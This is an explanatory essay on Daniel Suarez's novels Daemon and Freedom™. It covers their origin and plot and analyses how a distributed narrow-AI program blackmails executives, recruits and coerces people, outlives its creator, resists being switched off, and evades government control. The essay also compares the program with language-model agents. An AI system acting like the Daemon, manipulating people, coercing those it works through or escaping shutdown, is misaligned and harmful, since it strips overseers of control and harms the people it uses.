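# Daniel Suarez's Daemon and Freedom™: software that directs businesses through hired people

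## What are Daemon and Freedom™, and what happens in them?

*Daemon* (2006) and *Freedom™* (2010) are techno-thrillers by the American novelist Daniel Suarez that tell one story. When a computer game designer dies of cancer, a program he left on the Internet detects the news of his death and begins to carry out his plans. The program has his money but can't do physical work, so it gets people to do that work by hiring, tempting or blackmailing them. In the first book, it takes over companies from the inside. In the second, its followers build their own economy, and the people who ran the old economy go to war with them.

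### The author and the origin of the books

Suarez came to fiction from software. He grew up in New Jersey, studied English literature at the University of Delaware and meant to be a novelist. He moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s and wrote his first business software while managing commercial real estate, as he says in *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (Kuhr, 2015). He then spent nearly two decades designing systems for large corporations, especially databases, which hold the records a firm uses to manage its orders, payments and staff.

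That work gave him the idea. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalled looking at an algorithm (a set of steps for a computer to follow) and noticing that it "tells a thousand people what to do". He said this soon led him to think that somebody could put bots, small programs that act on their own, in the right places and do a great deal without anyone noticing. He also worried that his clients kept joining their systems into one uniform whole, which was efficient but, he thought, fragile. He thought nobody would read a white paper about the problem, so he wrote a thriller.

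Suarez began writing in 2002 and had 1,135 pages by early 2004. He thought a self-published book would be hard to sell, and a thousand-page one even harder, so he split the manuscript in two and restructured it. He looked for a literary agent for about a year but kept hearing that the book was "too technical". In December 2006 he therefore published the first half himself, by print on demand, under the name Leinad Zeraus, which is Daniel Suarez spelled backwards.

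Suarez has given two reasons for the pen name. He told Time that he did not want clients to learn he was writing about hacking while he was, as he put it, up to his elbows in their networks. Publishers Weekly's *The Power of the Web* (2008) reports that he wanted to be easier to find on Google. The web holds hundreds of Daniel Suarezes, but spelling his name backwards gave him the first ten pages of search results.

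*Daemon* spread by word of mouth among people who work with computers. Dutton reissued it in January 2009 under Suarez's real name, and it made the *New York Times* bestseller list that year. *Freedom™*, the second half of the story, followed on 7 January 2010. By the time Suarez returned to that half, banks had collapsed in ways he had thought outlandish when he first drafted it, so he pushed the story further ahead. He also spent months of 2008 travelling around the American Midwest, where much of the sequel takes place.

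### Daemons, distributed programs and narrow AI

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs unattended in the background and, in the first novel's words, "performs specified operations at predefined times or in response to certain events". A daemon might file incoming mail or start a backup at two in the morning, and almost every online service depends on such programs. The capitalized Daemon is the fictional program that the dead designer, Matthew Sobol, leaves behind, set to act when his obituary appears.

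The Daemon is also distributed, running as cooperating parts on many machines, so the police have no central machine to seize. Switching off one computer removes only one part, and other computers can replace it if they hold copies. An investigator in the novel guesses that each part has thousands of copies and that the Daemon can rebuild itself after losing a portion of them.

Narrow AI is software that does particular tasks by rules or learned patterns, without general understanding. In a talk also titled *Daemon*, Suarez (2008) gave everyday examples: the program whose credit score decides a mortgage application, the automated operator that gives out a phone number, and the toll system that reads license plates. He contrasted these with strong AI, the thinking machine of films, and compared narrow AI to parasites, which can be dangerous without being smart.

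Readers have disagreed about whether the Daemon is an AI. Time's interviewer called it a "superbrilliant artificial intelligence", while the *Daemon* page on TV Tropes, a fan encyclopedia, denies that it is an AI in any sense. One of the novel's characters takes a middle position, calling it "a narrow AI scripting application", meaning a program that runs prepared scripts in response to events. The political theorist Kevin Carson quotes this line in his review, which is reprinted on P2P Foundation's *Daemon* page. Suarez describes the Daemon in much the same way, and his description is the one to keep in mind for the plot.

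### The main characters

The novels have a large cast. These nine matter most:

- Matthew Sobol, cofounder and chief technology officer of the games company CyberStorm Entertainment, who designed the Daemon and is dead from the first page.
- Pete Sebeck, a detective sergeant in Ventura County, California, who investigates the first killings.
- Jon Ross, a Russian-born hacker and identity thief who helps the investigators and later joins the other side.
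- Natalie Philips, a cryptographer at the National Security Agency (NSA), who leads the government's work against the Daemon.
- Brian Gragg, a young criminal and gamer who takes the name Loki and becomes the Daemon's most powerful follower.
- Charles Mosely, a former drug dealer and convicted killer whom the Daemon gets out of prison by altering his record.
- Anji Anderson, a television reporter who has just lost her job and goes to work as the Daemon's propagandist.
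- Roy Merritt, an FBI agent who leads the assault on Sobol's house and becomes a folk hero to the people he fought.
- The Major, a military liaison officer with no other name, whose loyalty is to private contractors and the corporations behind them.

### The plot of *Daemon*

What follows gives away the endings of both books.

Suarez (2008) opens *Chapter 1:// Execution* with a Reuters notice that Sobol, architect of the online games *Over the Rhine* and *The Gate*, has died of brain cancer at 34. The chapter then turns to Joseph Pavlos, a CyberStorm programmer who lies dying on the ground, bleeding from the throat, and realizes that "Sobol's game finally made sense". A second programmer, Chopra Singh, dies soon afterwards. Both men had helped build parts of the Daemon without knowing what the parts were for, and the traps that kill them remove people who might have explained it.

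Sebeck traces the deaths to CyberStorm, the FBI takes over the case, and the authorities surround Sobol's mansion in Thousand Oaks. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Daemon*, an unmanned Hummer drives into the police lines, and sprinklers spray gasoline instead of water. Merritt, the only member of his team to survive, gets inside while on fire, and the building then blows up. These defences do little to protect the property, but they serve the plan by holding everybody's attention on the house while tens of millions of dollars leave Sobol's accounts for offshore banks and the program settles into corporate networks.

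To make people believe it doesn't exist, the Daemon next plants evidence that Sebeck invented the whole affair as a fraud. Anderson, whom it has recruited with the promise of a career, helps promote this story. The press loses interest in what it now calls the Daemon hoax, and Sebeck goes to death row.

Over the following months the program gains control of the computer systems of thousands of companies and keeps their executives quiet by threatening to wipe the companies' data. It also recruits people to carry out tasks in the physical world, whom this report calls operatives. Gragg becomes one after he finds a hidden level in one of Sobol's games and survives what turns out to be a recruitment test. Mosely leaves prison with a new identity and joins a worldwide operation to assassinate spammers.

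Some officials work out that Sebeck is innocent and that the Daemon is real. They let the execution go ahead anyway, because the hoax story keeps the public calm and, they hope, protects the infected companies from reprisal. Meanwhile the government gathers a secret task force under Philips, with Ross as an adviser. Gragg, now Loki, gets inside its headquarters and launches an attack that kills most of the staff. Merritt chases him through the streets until the Major, who fears publicity more than he wants Loki caught, shoots Merritt dead. Philips takes the blame and Ross goes into hiding.

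Sebeck wakes up after what looks like a lethal injection, because the Daemon's people have faked his death. (The Kirkus review of *Freedom™* has him still in jail at the end of the first book, but the Publishers Weekly review has him supposedly executed, which fits the rest of the plot.) A projected image of Sobol, recorded before he died, then explains why the program picked Sebeck. Sobol suspects that democracy cannot last in a technologically advanced society, because free people have too much power to destroy. He gives Sebeck the chance to prove him wrong. If Sebeck fails, humans "will serve society—not the other way around", as quoted on charlesreid1, a reader's website of excerpts from both novels.

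### The plot of *Freedom™*

Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to see a horrible villain at first and then, in the second book, to ask whether other villains in the world were doing worse. *Freedom™* starts with the Daemon "firmly in control", as its publisher, Penguin Random House, puts it. Early on, the program has dozens of financial executives and hedge fund managers killed. Gasoline reaches eighteen dollars a gallon, and most of the public still thinks the Daemon was a hoax.

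The Daemon now has millions of operatives. They communicate over the darknet, a private encrypted network (unrelated to the real anonymous web of that name). Special glasses show them D-Space, which overlays the physical world with virtual objects and labels that outsiders cannot see. An operative who looks at a stranger on the street, for example, sees the person's rank and rating floating overhead. Sebeck, a reluctant operative, spends months following a glowing line in D-Space called the Thread across the country, and he comes to see that it leads him to events more than to places.

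Many of these events concern the holons, largely self-sufficient local communities that the darknet connects. In New Mexico, Sebeck finds a Native American community building a giant solar tower for power and water. In Greeley, Iowa, he finds machine shops on a renovated Main Street, and farmers who have stopped planting corn for the processing industry and returned to growing food. He keeps raising objections, and tells his guide that the money behind the tower was originally stolen. She half agrees, adding that one could say the same of many things people now admire.

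In a passage that charlesreid1 reproduces, analysts at a firm that serves the Major's employers notice that applications for farm subsidies have fallen by ninety percent in certain counties. The Major immediately realizes that only the Daemon could have caused it. His employers have been preparing a digital weapon, and now they need an army as well. Private soldiers move into the Midwest under orders to kill everyone they find in the darknet communities and burn every building.

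The plotters call their digital plan Operation Exorcist. The Daemon has installed a Destroy function in every company it controls so that it can carry out its threat to wipe their data. The plotters intend to trigger this function themselves, erasing the records of almost 80 percent of the world's most powerful corporations. A second script sends a faulty version of the command to a chosen group of companies, which traps the function in an endless loop and leaves those companies immune. The plotters have already moved their wealth into that group. They then plan a three-day blackout, on the advice of social psychologists who expect panic to make people eager for strong leadership. They have brought Philips to their headquarters at Sky Ranch to serve as an expert witness afterwards, but Philips finds the flaw in the Daemon's code suspiciously simple.

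She is right to, because Sobol put it there as bait. When the plotters use it, the Daemon broadcasts their scheme to the public and strips them of their fortunes.

The fighting on the ground also turns against the Major's side. Greeley's defenders are close to defeat when a virtual figure of Merritt, which the operatives built together in his memory, directs laser-armed drones against the attackers. Loki attacks Sky Ranch. The Major had earlier captured him and removed his eyes, tongue and fingertips to use his identity on the darknet. Loki returns with artificial replacements and an army of driverless cars and sword-bearing robot motorcycles, and he kills civilians as well as soldiers. Other operatives lower his reputation score, the rating that members give one another, and when he refuses to stop, the figure of Merritt cuts his rank to almost nothing.

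Sebeck, accompanied by Ross and Philips, follows the Thread to its end in a Texas cemetery, where Sobol's image is waiting. It concedes that what Sobol did was reckless, perhaps among the worst things anyone has done, and asks Sebeck to answer yes or no to the question "Should I destroy the Daemon?" Sebeck is an odd judge, because the program took his name, his job and his family from him and killed his friends. He lets it keep running, though earlier in the journey he had thought of it as a parasite trying to become a partner, one that steered people toward preserving civilization and left them less free.

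Ten days after the battle, the Major climbs out of the shelter under Sky Ranch where he has been hiding, using Loki's stolen identity. He meets the robot motorcycles and a computer-controlled Nazi officer from one of Sobol's games, who has promised Loki revenge.

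## How does a program that understands nothing carry out a plan?

By the end of *Freedom™* the Daemon has brought down fortunes and helped to start a new economy without understanding any of it. Suarez said so in a 2011 interview for the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which P2P Foundation reprints. The interviewer, Frank Rieger, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, was doubtful. He said that Sobol must have had supernatural powers to write all that software, test it and model how events might turn out, and he asked whether Suarez expected a breakthrough in programming or software that could improve itself.

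Suarez answered that an incremental advance would be enough. He described the Daemon as a "transmedia news-reading, human-manipulation engine" and said it is essentially a logic tree.

### The logic tree and the task loop

A logic tree is a set of tests joined by branches. The program checks whether a condition holds, and the result determines which test or instruction comes next. On an automated phone line, for example, pressing 1 leads to a menu about bills and pressing 2 leads to a menu about repairs. Callers reach the right department even though the machine doesn't understand what a bill is. The Daemon's tree works the same way, but it is far bigger and its branches sit on many computers.

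Before it had any followers, Suarez told Rieger, the Daemon had three goals:

- infect corporate networks;
- gain human followers, using consumer data and social networks as a map for finding them;
- manage what those followers do, so that tasks get finished.

It makes sense for the program to enter corporate networks first, because they hold money and records that show which people might be worth approaching. It has nobody to manage until it has recruited some of them.

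To manage its followers, the Daemon runs through the same few steps again and again:

1. It posts a task for somebody to do.
2. It attaches a reward for doing the task, or a threat for refusing.
3. It scans several public news feeds for signs that the task is done.
4. It takes the branch that fits the result, which usually means posting another task.

Sobol's obituary starts the plan. A dormant program only has to find his name, his company and the report of his death together. According to TV Tropes, it then triggers other systems, which start further processes, including the traps for Pavlos and Singh. In the first chapter, Pavlos also knows of Sobol's death from the news ("that's what the news said"). The program doesn't have to reward or threaten anyone at this stage, because Sobol prepared the traps in advance.

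Later operations use people and go through the whole loop. In the killing of the spammers, each task is to kill a particular person. Mosely takes part in return for his freedom, and the Daemon can send him back to prison if he backs out. Murders are normally reported in the news, so a program can search for the victim's name in news reports, mark the task as done when it finds it, and issue the next. It could also count spam messages, since the killings cut the world's spam by 80 percent.

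All of this depends on matching words, which is a serious weakness. The program that reads the obituary can't verify that Sobol is dead, so a good forgery would have set off the killings while he was alive. An enemy who understood the loop could feed it false reports of finished tasks. Suarez addresses this by having the Daemon supplement the news with its followers, who serve as "its eyes and ears" and have a stake in keeping the system running.

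The followers also supply the judgment that the tasks require. An operative who is turning a car into a weapon has to deal with a part that doesn't fit and a neighbor who asks questions, and the tree has no branch for dealing with the neighbor. The Daemon sets the goal and leaves the details to the operative, so most of the intelligence in the plan comes from people.

Some of the program's behavior needs no judgment from anyone. In a passage of *Freedom™* that charlesreid1 reproduces, Sebeck recalls learning that the Daemon becomes less virulent as it spreads and more ruthless as it contracts. A count of working copies would be enough to drive this change, even though it looks like an animal defending itself.

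### Could Sobol have planned for everything?

Like Rieger, the reviewer in Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a series on books that security professionals ought to read, found Sobol's foresight hard to believe, despite loving both novels. Sobol foresees every major response over three years and prepares a plan for each one, and everything then happens without a glitch. The reviewer contrasted this with needing regular restarts just to keep a web browser working.

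Suppose Sobol's opponents can respond in three ways at each of twenty moments. A script with a separate path for every sequence of responses would need 3^20 paths, or about 3.5 billion, which is too many for anyone to write. But a logic tree doesn't have to record how it reached a given point. If it tests only whether each task is done, the paths merge after every step, and Sobol would need only twenty tests, each with a fallback if the task isn't done.

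Sobol can also cut down the number of responses. TV Tropes quotes Ross as saying that Sobol's AI succeeds because "it doesn't anticipate you — it manipulates you". Game designers do this all the time. They can't predict what each player will do, so they build the level so that most players end up at the same door and believe they chose it.

The false weakness in the Daemon's code is the best example. Sobol only had to guess that someone powerful would find it and try to use it to turn the Daemon against its followers. He didn't have to know who his enemies would be, when they would strike or what they would say to each other beforehand.

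Other parts of the plot need much more luck. For Sebeck to wake up after his execution, a jury must convict him, the courts must reject his appeals, and the state must carry out the sentence on a schedule that suits the Daemon. Warwick says the first novel spans fourteen months, while real death-row cases in the United States usually take many years. It is hard to see how the Daemon could manipulate all those people into hurrying without one of them noticing.

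Even a plan that covers every response can fail because the software is faulty. An August 2010 review on Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, makes this point by comparing the Daemon to multiplayer online games, which were Sobol's own trade. Companies test these games at length with players and fix what goes wrong before releasing them to the public. The Daemon has many intricate parts that nobody has ever tried at full scale, or at all, yet they work the first time. Sobol couldn't have tested the whole system, though he could have tested some parts on the huge number of people who played his games, where the Daemon finds recruits.

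Suarez told Rieger that a program like the Daemon is beyond any single person, "but so is most software". The developers at Sobol's company unwittingly built the parts. This makes the testing problem worse, because a programmer who doesn't know what a component is for can check that it matches its instructions, but not that it will work with the rest.

Suarez's better reply is that Sobol didn't write most of it. Sobol supplied the first tasks, and as followers gained power they issued their own, adding branches to the tree. Suarez said that by the time there were millions of followers, the Daemon was no longer what Sobol had envisioned. When Rieger asked about self-improving algorithms, Suarez pointed to these people, whose votes give the system feedback on what is working. Loki says something similar in *Freedom™*, when he tells an NSA agent that the followers don't obey the Daemon "like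 automatons" and that its network is "just a reflection of the people in it". *A New Hegemonic Hope* (Giguère, 2013) quotes this passage in discussing the novels' idea of agency.

This reply is much more convincing for the second book than for the first, because followers can repair the program only after it has recruited them. The obituary reader, the traps, the first break-ins at companies and the recruitment of the first gamers all had to work before there was anyone to fix them.

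Suarez granted that such a system would make all sorts of errors. He had written scenes in which the Daemon failed or left a follower "marooned in a hopeless logic loop". He thought they were accurate but cut them because they distracted from the story. The Daemon's nearly perfect record is therefore partly the result of editing, and the missing scenes would have answered some of the reviewers' complaints. He said such failures wouldn't bring down the whole system because Sobol had tried to remove all single points of failure. An error might end one thread of the plan or kill one person, but the rest would carry on.

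### How much redundancy helps

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that last reply is. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each of which must succeed before the next can begin, and each step works 95 percent of the time. The chance that all twenty work is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36 percent. A plan made entirely of reliable steps would fail nearly two times out of three.

Now suppose the program makes three independent attempts at each step. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, and the chance of that is 0.05^3, or 0.000125. The chance of getting through all twenty steps becomes

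(1 − 0.05^3)^20 ≈ 0.9975,

or about 99.75 percent. The difference is even greater for longer plans. With a hundred steps, the plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time with single attempts, and almost 99 percent of the time with three attempts at each step. Sobol doesn't need perfect software if he can afford to do everything three times.

But the calculation assumes that attempts fail independently and that the program reliably detects failures so that it can try again. If either assumption is wrong, the plan fails much more often. If every step carries a 1 percent chance of a common problem that defeats all three attempts, the twenty-step plan succeeds only about 82 percent of the time. If there is no common problem but the program records one failure in ten as a success and moves on, the figure is about 90 percent.

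Thousands of copies of a component protect the Daemon against the loss of machines, but they all contain the same code and therefore the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence fails. Suarez had worried about this uniformity in his clients' systems. The flaw in the Destroy function was bait, but if it had been an ordinary bug, it would have been in every company at once, and no number of copies would have helped.

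Many steps also allow only one attempt. If the trap for Pavlos had misfired, he would have survived, frightened and able to tell the police what he had built. If the faked execution had gone wrong, Sebeck would have died. Redundancy works best in recruitment, because when one gamer fails the test, thousands more are still playing.

It is just as hard to believe that the Daemon can reliably check events through the news, since it fools the press so easily itself. For months the newspapers in the story report that the Daemon is a hoax, and later they report that Sebeck is dead. Both reports are false, and the Daemon helped bring about both.

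### Control without intelligence

Suarez had made a more general case in August 2008, in the talk where he compared narrow AI to parasites. He gave it at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organization that promotes long-term thinking. Saffo (2008) notes in *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"* that Peter Schwartz wrote the published summary, so its wording may be Schwartz's.

The argument in the Long Now summary is roughly that businesses adopt bots because they are useful, and soon can't do without them. As the bots multiply, so do the cameras and sensors that supply them with data, and each bot takes over a decision that a person used to make. Eventually a few people who understand the machinery can run everything, while everyone else is "unable to make decisions of any consequence". The summary calls bots "vectors for despotism". Even those few can lose control. If the only person who knows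 the password to a company's bot dies, the bot keeps running and nobody can direct it. This is more or less what happens when Sobol dies, though he intended it.

A program doesn't need to be clever to direct people. Suarez gave Rieger the example of credit scores. People change how they live to raise their scores, much as players work to reach the next level of a game. If the scoring program makes a mistake, only the person suffers. In *Freedom™*, Laney Price shows his companion Sebeck the personal data floating above shoppers in a mall. Price says that anyone who changed the data could change the course of the shoppers' lives, and that "you don't even need to be human to exert power over these people".

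According to the summary, Suarez's remedy was a new encrypted network that would admit only verified humans. It would have augmented reality tools for spotting bots in the physical world and a few tame bots to help. Apart from the killings, the darknet in the novels is close to this.

In *Weak AI Will Win*, written the day after the talk, the writer Jonathan Stray agreed with the diagnosis but doubted the cure. He accepted that all the traditional disasters of machine intelligence are possible without a machine that thinks. He imagined a huge number of "stupid but autonomous agents", most of them privately owned and closed to inspection. They improve without evolving on their own, because their owners keep paying programmers to make them slightly more efficient. Soon there are too many for any one person to understand how they might interact.

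Stray raised the same objection to the clean network. Suarez wanted every bot on it to be open-source so that people could vet its code. Stray replied that people can vet a program but can't predict what thousands of vetted programs will do together. He also thought people would hand over control on the new network, as they had on the old one, because each small piece of automation makes life easier.

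A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a center for practical ethics, gives an example of what Stray had in mind. In a pricing war, two simple programs pushed the price of a book about flies to $23 million. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1 percent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 percent more than the first. Each rule is sensible enough by itself, and a reader could check both in a minute. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, every round, so after 62 rounds a $50 book costs more than $23 million.

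Examples like this show that simple programs can do great damage that nobody intended, but the novels need more than that. The Daemon carries out a long plan that somebody did intend, against opponents trying to stop it, which is much harder. Cambridge University Press' *Warning* (2017) argues that a system needs intelligence to handle situations that no one predicted, and that the near-term danger comes from autonomous systems with too little of it. On this view, a stupid program left in charge would blunder and hurt people, but it would be unlikely to win a war. The Daemon escapes this objection only because people handle unpredicted situations for it. Without them, it could only match words in the news.

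### Rules and language models

Today's AI agents don't depend on people in the same way. They use a language model to choose actions, and tools such as email and browsers to carry them out. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, and the model works out the next step from whatever it has just read, so no programmer has to write a branch for the curious neighbor. An agent could also compare Sobol's obituary with other reports and conclude that something was wrong, though it might be mistaken.

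But an agent built on a language model is harder to predict than the Daemon. An investigator with a complete copy of the Daemon's rules could, given enough time, work out what it would do in response to a given headline. Nobody can do that by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a language model, and the same model may respond to the same headline differently each time. Running the model three times also doesn't produce three independent attempts, because a mistake made by one copy is likely to be repeated by the others.

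## How does the program take control of companies?

Suarez gave the Daemon three goals, the first of which was to infect corporate networks, and most of its later power comes from this. Companies give it a steady income, and they can make and ship almost anything without asking why. To capture them, the program gets its own money, infects their computers and finds helpers among their staff before it tells the executives.

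### Money, infection and inside help

Early in the first novel, Natalie Philips says that Sobol sent abroad tens of millions of dollars from his own accounts, plus money he had borrowed on large lines of credit in the months before he died. Kevin Carson quotes her speech in his review on P2P Foundation.

A line of credit lets a customer borrow up to a limit at any time, and banks grant one because they expect to be repaid. Sobol knew he was dying when he borrowed, and his lenders unknowingly helped finance an attack on companies like themselves. By the time they could make a claim on his estate, the cash was abroad and his house had blown up.

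This money matters because the Daemon doesn't control any companies yet. Philips asks her listeners to picture a program that never dies, can buy goods and services, and "has no fear of punishment". The Daemon can pay for equipment and people long before it has captured a company that could pay for them.

The Daemon then fills corporate and government systems with worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. Suarez describes a few break-ins in detail but explains the spread across thousands of companies with a general argument about efficiency. In a passage of *Freedom™* on charlesreid1, Ross reflects that the uniform networks that move money and information between markets in fractions of a second also left those markets open to the Daemon. Many companies use just-in-time management, in which software orders each part shortly before the factory needs it. The Daemon's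 bots can therefore pose as "high-level management strategy", order goods and delete the evidence.

Suppose a machine shop receives an order for 400 steel brackets through the usual system and in the usual format, with payment guaranteed. Nobody there has a reason to ask head office what the brackets are for.

Worms can't reach a backup tape on a shelf, so a person has to destroy it. Carson notes that the Daemon recruits defectors inside the companies very easily, because layoffs and benefit cuts have left so many employees disgruntled. These insiders make the later threat much more believable, since a company can't protect itself just by keeping copies off the network.

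Recruiting them ought to be dangerous. Suppose the Daemon approaches three employees at each of 1,000 companies, and each employee is 99.9 percent certain to keep quiet. The chance that all 3,000 do so is

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent, so somebody would almost certainly talk. Suarez leaves this step largely unexplained. The best defense of it is that talking might not achieve much. An employee who tells the police that a dead game designer has offered him a job sounds like a crank, especially once the newspapers have called the Daemon a hoax.

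### Sobol's message to executives

The executives find out last, because an earlier warning would have let them disconnect their systems and back up their records somewhere safe. They learn of the takeover from a video Sobol recorded before he died.

Sobol opens his pitch to companies, in a passage that TV Tropes' *Quotes / The Plague* reproduces, by saying that evolution split life into independent organisms and parasites, and that the parasites did better. Each side keeps evolving to beat the other. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

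*From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), an article in the journal *Humanities*, quotes a later part of the speech. Sobol says that successful parasites "become part of us" rather than killing their hosts, so the hosts do all the work of keeping them alive. His example is Sacculina, which burrows into a saltwater crab, spreads into its brain and controls it.

He then tells the executives that the Daemon controls their "global IT function", meaning all their computing. The terms, as Carson and the Palo Alto Networks review describe them, are these:

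- The company goes on doing business as before, and nobody outside should notice a change.
- It gives the Daemon a small percentage of its revenue.
- It follows some basic rules of behavior. An Australian executive in *Freedom™* mentions one of them, a penalty for long supply chains.
- If the Daemon detects any contact with the authorities, it wipes all the company's data, including the backups.

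A company that loses its records no longer knows which customers owe it money, what it has promised to deliver or how much to pay anyone. Even though it still has its buildings and staff, it may go bankrupt before it can work these things out.

Sobol also makes the arrangement sound attractive by suggesting that the systems may run better than they did under the executives, and that cooperating firms will take market share from those that don't cooperate.

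Suarez describes the payment in *Freedom™* as "essentially a tax on corporations" that lawyers can't avoid by moving the headquarters to Bermuda. It pays for things like medical care for the Daemon's followers. *Digital Gnosticism, Cybernetic Apocalypse, and the Rebirth of the Tragic Hero*, an essay in the online newsletter Interpretating Culture, compares it to a protection racket, because the Daemon takes its cut and keeps other parasites away. The racket is the closer comparison, since companies can challenge a tax in court and lobby to change it, but here even calling a lawyer might be fatal. The Daemon also collects actual protection money from the criminal gangs it allows to survive.

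### Why companies give in

An example with invented numbers illustrates the pressure to pay. A company worth $1 billion would lose 3 percent of its value, or $30 million, by paying the tribute for as long as the Daemon lasts. If the company resists, it has a 90 percent chance of losing everything. That is an expected loss of $900 million, thirty times the cost of paying.

The executives don't have to be sure that the threat is real. Paying costs 3 percent of $1 billion, so resisting alone makes financial sense only if the chance of destruction is below 3 percent. An executive who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the video is genuine should still pay.

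Now suppose that the Daemon has captured 1,000 such companies, and that it can't survive if at least half of them go to the authorities on the same morning. In that case each company that resists has only a 1 percent chance of losing everything, an average loss of $10 million. If fewer than half resist, the risk for each of them stays at 90 percent. One company's average losses look like this:

| | At least half of the companies resist | Fewer than half resist |
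|---|---|---|
| This company resists | $10 million | $900 million |
| This company complies | nothing | $30 million |

If all 1,000 companies resisted together, they would lose about $10 billion on average, compared with $30 billion if they all paid. Yet each company does better by complying, whatever the others do, unless its own decision would tip the balance. If the others win, a company that complied gets its freedom without taking the risk, and if they fail, it has avoided ruin. With 1,000 companies, hardly any executive could expect to make the deciding choice.

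Sobol's remark about market share makes resistance even less attractive. If a market has ten equal companies, each worth $1 billion, and the Daemon destroys one for refusing, the other nine can take its customers. If they divide them equally and their value grows in line with sales, each is then worth about $1.11 billion. The 3 percent tribute reduces that to $1.08 billion, which is still more than before the Daemon arrived. The survivors break even once companies with 3 percent of the market have refused and been destroyed. According to Palo Alto Networks, many companies in the novels do refuse, so the executives who gave in may well be richer.

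This probably overstates the benefit, because some of the ruined companies would be the survivors' suppliers and customers. A percentage of revenue also takes a much larger share of profit from some businesses than from others. A levy of 0.6 percent of revenue would take 3 percent of the profit of a software company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar, but 30 percent of the profit of a supermarket that keeps 2 cents. Suarez doesn't give the rate or explain whether it varies, but a single rate high enough to fund a new economy might bankrupt the businesses with the thinnest margins.

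The threat works partly because no person has to carry it out. A human blackmailer who destroys a company also destroys his own income from it, so his victim might hope that he will hesitate or accept less. TV Tropes points out that the Daemon can't negotiate because it is too dumb to reason with. It erases the data if its rules require it. This is one of the few places in the plot where a cleverer program might have done worse.

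### Why everyone keeps the secret

Companies would have to talk to each other to agree to resist together, and the ban on contacting the authorities makes that very difficult. An executive can't tell from outside whether a rival has received the same video. The Daemon can read his message if he asks by email, and an angry employee working for the Daemon may overhear him if he asks in person.

Still, he could leave his phone at home, walk to a police officer's house and explain everything. The Daemon reads messages and news reports and has people in his office, but it has no obvious way of hearing that conversation, and Suarez doesn't explain how it would find out. It might notice only when the police acted, which could be too late if they had planned well.

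The executive has his own reason to stay silent, because many customers and banks would leave at once if they learned that he had lost control of the company's records. The company might then fail even if the Daemon did nothing.

The government has a similar worry about the whole economy. At a meeting in *Freedom™*, one speaker argues that capital is now "ones and zeros in a database" rather than gold bars, and that purely financial transactions outweigh trade in real goods and services by twenty to one. He says the Daemon could disrupt this system, destroying trust and causing global economic chaos in minutes. If the government admitted that a dead man's program controlled thousands of companies but couldn't say which, people might pull their money out of healthy companies as well as infected ones.

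This is why officials keep up the hoax story, even though it means Sebeck's execution. But the story also leaves every executive to face Sobol's video alone. It may ruin some of the companies it was meant to save, because an executive who believes the newspapers could take the video for a prank, decide the risk is well under 3 percent, and call the police.

### Ownership and control

Legally, the Daemon takes much less than Time's interviewer suggested in describing it as "seizing the assets of major corporations". The company still owns its factories and owes its debts. The shareholders still own the company, receive dividends from whatever profit is left, and elect the directors, who appoint the managers.

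The Daemon gains control over a company's money, data and operations. It runs the software that sends payments, so it can send or stop them. It can read, change or erase the company's records, and give a factory instructions that appear to come from management. Shareholders could still legally vote to sell that factory, but the sale would depend on records and payments that the Daemon could block. The directors would also have to consider whether the sale broke one of the Daemon's rules.

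Controlling companies this way costs far less than owning them. Taking over a company usually means buying more than half of its shares, which costs at least $500 million for a $1 billion company. Sobol's tens of millions wouldn't have been enough for even one such company. The Daemon instead infects the networks of thousands of companies and uses them while their shareholders keep paying for the buildings, wages and lawsuits. These companies are like Sobol's crab, which still looks like a crab and still has to find its own food.

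The essay on Interpretating Culture gives the example of Russell Vanowen, chief executive of the financial conglomerate Leland Equity Group. He has wealth and political connections, but he can do nothing against a program that controls his company's data and operations. When the Daemon confronts him by voice, it drains his personal fortune in an instant. Executives therefore have a reason to obey even if they care little about their shareholders.

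Ross unintentionally makes the best case against the arrangement, because a question he asks in *Freedom™* applies equally to every executive who has seen Sobol's video. He travels to China to recruit an old friend, Shen Liang, whose company depends on the goodwill of powerful people. Ross says that someone has threatened to confiscate the company if Shen doesn't perform, and asks whether a free person lives like that.

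The Daemon also seems to own a few companies outright. Anji Anderson, the reporter who spreads its propaganda, is a well-paid consultant to Daedalus Research, Inc., which the narration describes as "no doubt owned by the Daemon" (quoted in *From Parasite to Symbiont*). The plot doesn't address who is listed as the legal owner of such companies.

A company like Daedalus could also help explain how thousands of firms pay tribute without their auditors noticing. It could send invoices for advice it never gave, and the payments would look like ordinary consulting fees. But the Daemon can't alter bank and tax records as easily as it alters a company's own books. If thousands of unrelated companies began paying similar percentages of revenue to a small group of consultants, somebody comparing those records might see the pattern.

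### The corporate side tries to take the Daemon over

The companies' most powerful investors eventually fight back, but they want to use the Daemon as well as defeat it. They start by influencing the government's response. TV Tropes describes secret meetings at which the heads of the intelligence agencies argue about what to do. Corporate representatives join near the end of the first book and gradually take control, and in the second they have the head of the NSA imprisoned on false charges. Unless their own companies had escaped infection, Sobol had forbidden this kind of contact, and Suarez doesn't make clear why the Daemon fails to punish it.

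Ross anticipates this and tells Philips that the people in charge were never going to let her task force stop the Daemon, because "private industry is your government". He sees the conflict as a fight between two artificial organisms and the Daemon as "just a new species of corporation".

In Operation Exorcist, the investors take over one part of the Daemon, the Destroy function, and use it to wipe the companies that the rest of the program depends on. Readers describe the plan differently, and the two accounts here are both partly right. Carson thinks the investors want to hack the Daemon and use its powers to restore their hold on a failing financial system. Bookreporter describes an attempt to get rid of the Daemon, destroy the darknet and reclaim control of the electronic world.

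Sobol had warned that the Daemon would destroy companies' data if anyone tried to retake control. The threat had worked because executives didn't want to lose their companies. The plotters' wealth is already in companies they expect to be immune, so they no longer mind if the others disappear. Connelly, who gives the order, knows about Sobol's warning and asks himself why they should wait for the Daemon to act: "Why not be the first?"

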